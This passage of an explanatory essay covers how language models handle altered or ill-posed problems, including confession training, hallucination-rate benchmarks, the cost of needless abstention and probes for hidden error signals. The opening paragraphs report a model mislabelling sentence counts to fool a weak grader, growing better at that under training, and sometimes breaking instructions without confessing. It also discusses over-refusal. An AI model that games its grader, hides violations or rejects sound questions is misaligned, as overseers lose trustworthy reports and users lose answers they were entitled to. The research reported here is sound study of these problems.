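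In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, and the labels could fool a weak grader. Its confession stated that the letter did not meet the requirement. When OpenAI trained a model against such a grader, the model's letters became better at fooling the grader, but its confessions became more accurate.

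In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, it can expect more reward from cheating. In the confession, the model can easily describe the trick and the grader can easily confirm it, so the model can expect more reward from honesty.

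In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. The proportion of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, since the model sometimes obeyed its instructions. Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not realised it was making. Confession training might therefore help when a model notices an impossible step and carries on, as GLM-5.1 did. It offers less help when a model mistakes the altered chameleon puzzle for the original, because the model does not know it has made an error.

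A model can describe its own faults fluently and still have poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then explained their mistakes after seeing the right answers. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

Other researchers have tried to improve how models check their work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it and needed fewer tokens to solve problems. The researchers also inserted mistakes into partial solutions to test how well the models check their work while reasoning. Such training could help a model notice a bad method, but only if the training solutions include arguments in which every line is correct but which do not answer the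 question.

### How often current models guess

Some of the newest frontier models now abstain readily when they do not know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports what the company calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

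The rate covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly. In October 2026, it was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models guessed slightly more often, with rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

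A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. The table gives approximate percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

The test's net score is right answers minus wrong answers, with no penalty for abstaining. Carbon scores 54, Claude 48 and Argon 46. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 44, Argon 42 and Claude 13. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

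Artificial Analysis (2026) includes the test in its overall index of model ability, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding guesses for 5%. This gives developers who want to rank high on the index at least some incentive to train models to abstain. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined did not provide that incentive.

These results concern facts, and a model that rarely guesses about facts may still accept a false premise. Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less about facts than Claude Opus 5.5, but it scored only about half as high on BrokenArXiv's false mathematical claims. Two models cannot establish a general pattern, but the reversal is a good reason to test the two skills separately.

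### The price of caution

A warning stops being useful if it appears on too many sound answers. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions are flawed, and a model detects 90% of the flaws but also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound questions. It rejects 45 flawed questions and 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions cannot reveal these mistakes, because they contain no sound questions.

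*TIPS* (2026) detects ill-posed questions from a model's internal activity, then alters that activity to steer the model towards abstaining or asking for clarification. It warns that detection errors may cause needless abstention. The two Gemini models show how many right answers might be lost through caution in practice. Carbon, which abstains less, gives 10 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones, though some of the difference may come from Carbon's greater knowledge.

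Stating a confidence is more useful than refusing, because the reader still gets the answer. If a model gives its proof a 30% chance of being correct, someone looking for ideas can still try it, and someone who needs a result to build on can ignore it. The stated confidence helps neither reader if it is wrong when the model has misread the problem.

### Sincere mistakes and internal signals

The main objection to all these methods is that a model which mistakes an altered problem for a familiar one may be sincerely confident in its wrong answer. Even perfect calibration on average does not rule this out. For example, out of 1,000 problems that look familiar, 950 might be originals and 50 altered. A model that solves all the originals, fails all the altered versions and reports 95% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though it is 95% confident in each of its 50 wrong answers.

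With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, this model would average 0.95², or about 0.90. Learning to tell altered problems from unaltered ones, without solving any more of them, would raise the average only to 0.95. The gain would be about 0.001 if just one problem in 1,000 were altered, and 0.25 if half were. Adding many altered problems to the training set would therefore reward the model much more for detecting the changes, though it might still fail to learn how.

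The objection would be weaker if the model's internal activity already indicated the error. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to detect wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. In one solution, the model used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week and got 7,800 instead of 1,820. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, but the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.932. A correct solution with the same stated confidence scored 0.004.

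The paper concludes that the model knows it is wrong without admitting it, but a successful probe does not prove this. The probe was trained on labelled solutions and may detect features that the model does not use. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe that recovers the right answer to a sum may have learned to do the sum itself. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) is similarly cautious about factual questions, because its probe's labels show whether the model can reach a correct answer in several tries, not whether it recognises its own error.

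Some probes may mainly detect hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, adding internal activity to a measure of question difficulty did little to improve predictions of which answers were right across different questions. Internal activity could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so it reflected more than difficulty.

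The signals also depend on the subject. The mathematics probe in *Hidden Error Awareness* did little better than guessing on common-sense questions, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while probes trained on those questions reached 0.63 to 0.69. A developer therefore could not count on a probe trained on ordinary slips, such as using 30 for the days in a week, to detect borrowed methods.

Liu and colleagues' classifier already suggested that, for flawed questions, what a model represents can differ from what it writes. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a mathematics problem is solvable and whether the model's reasoning treats it as solvable. A similar study of altered problems could use one probe for whether the familiar method still works and another for whether the model uses it. If the first probe succeeded on problems where the model went wrong,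 training might be able to use its signal. Otherwise, a reward for honest confidence would have less information to use.

### Calibrated models on altered problems

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a model trained for calibration becomes less confident when it borrows an unsuitable method. An experiment could train three copies of one model on the same number of problems. The first copy would get a reward for correct answers, the second would get the calibration reward, and the third would get the calibration reward and have altered problems in its training set. All three would then attempt famous problems, hard perturbations, unpuzzles and reworded unpuzzles. The altered test problems should come from different templates than those in training, so that the third copy couldn't succeed by remembering particular changes.

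Readers would sort the wrong solutions into borrowed methods and other errors without seeing the model's stated confidence. If the objection is right, the calibrated model should be about as confident in its borrowed solutions as in its correct solutions to the famous originals, and clearly less confident in its other errors. Lower confidence in the borrowed solutions would show that the reward had taught the model something about when a method fits, provided the model had not simply become less confident about every strange question. To check this, the experiment would also have to measure the model's confidence in its correct solutions to the altered problems.

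The test would need many problems or repeated attempts. Only 9 of o1-mini's errors on MATH-Perturb's hard perturbations gave the original problem's answer, far too few to compare levels of confidence. Anyone reading the solutions should also flag right answers reached by unsound arguments, because a reward based only on final answers encourages full confidence in those answers too.
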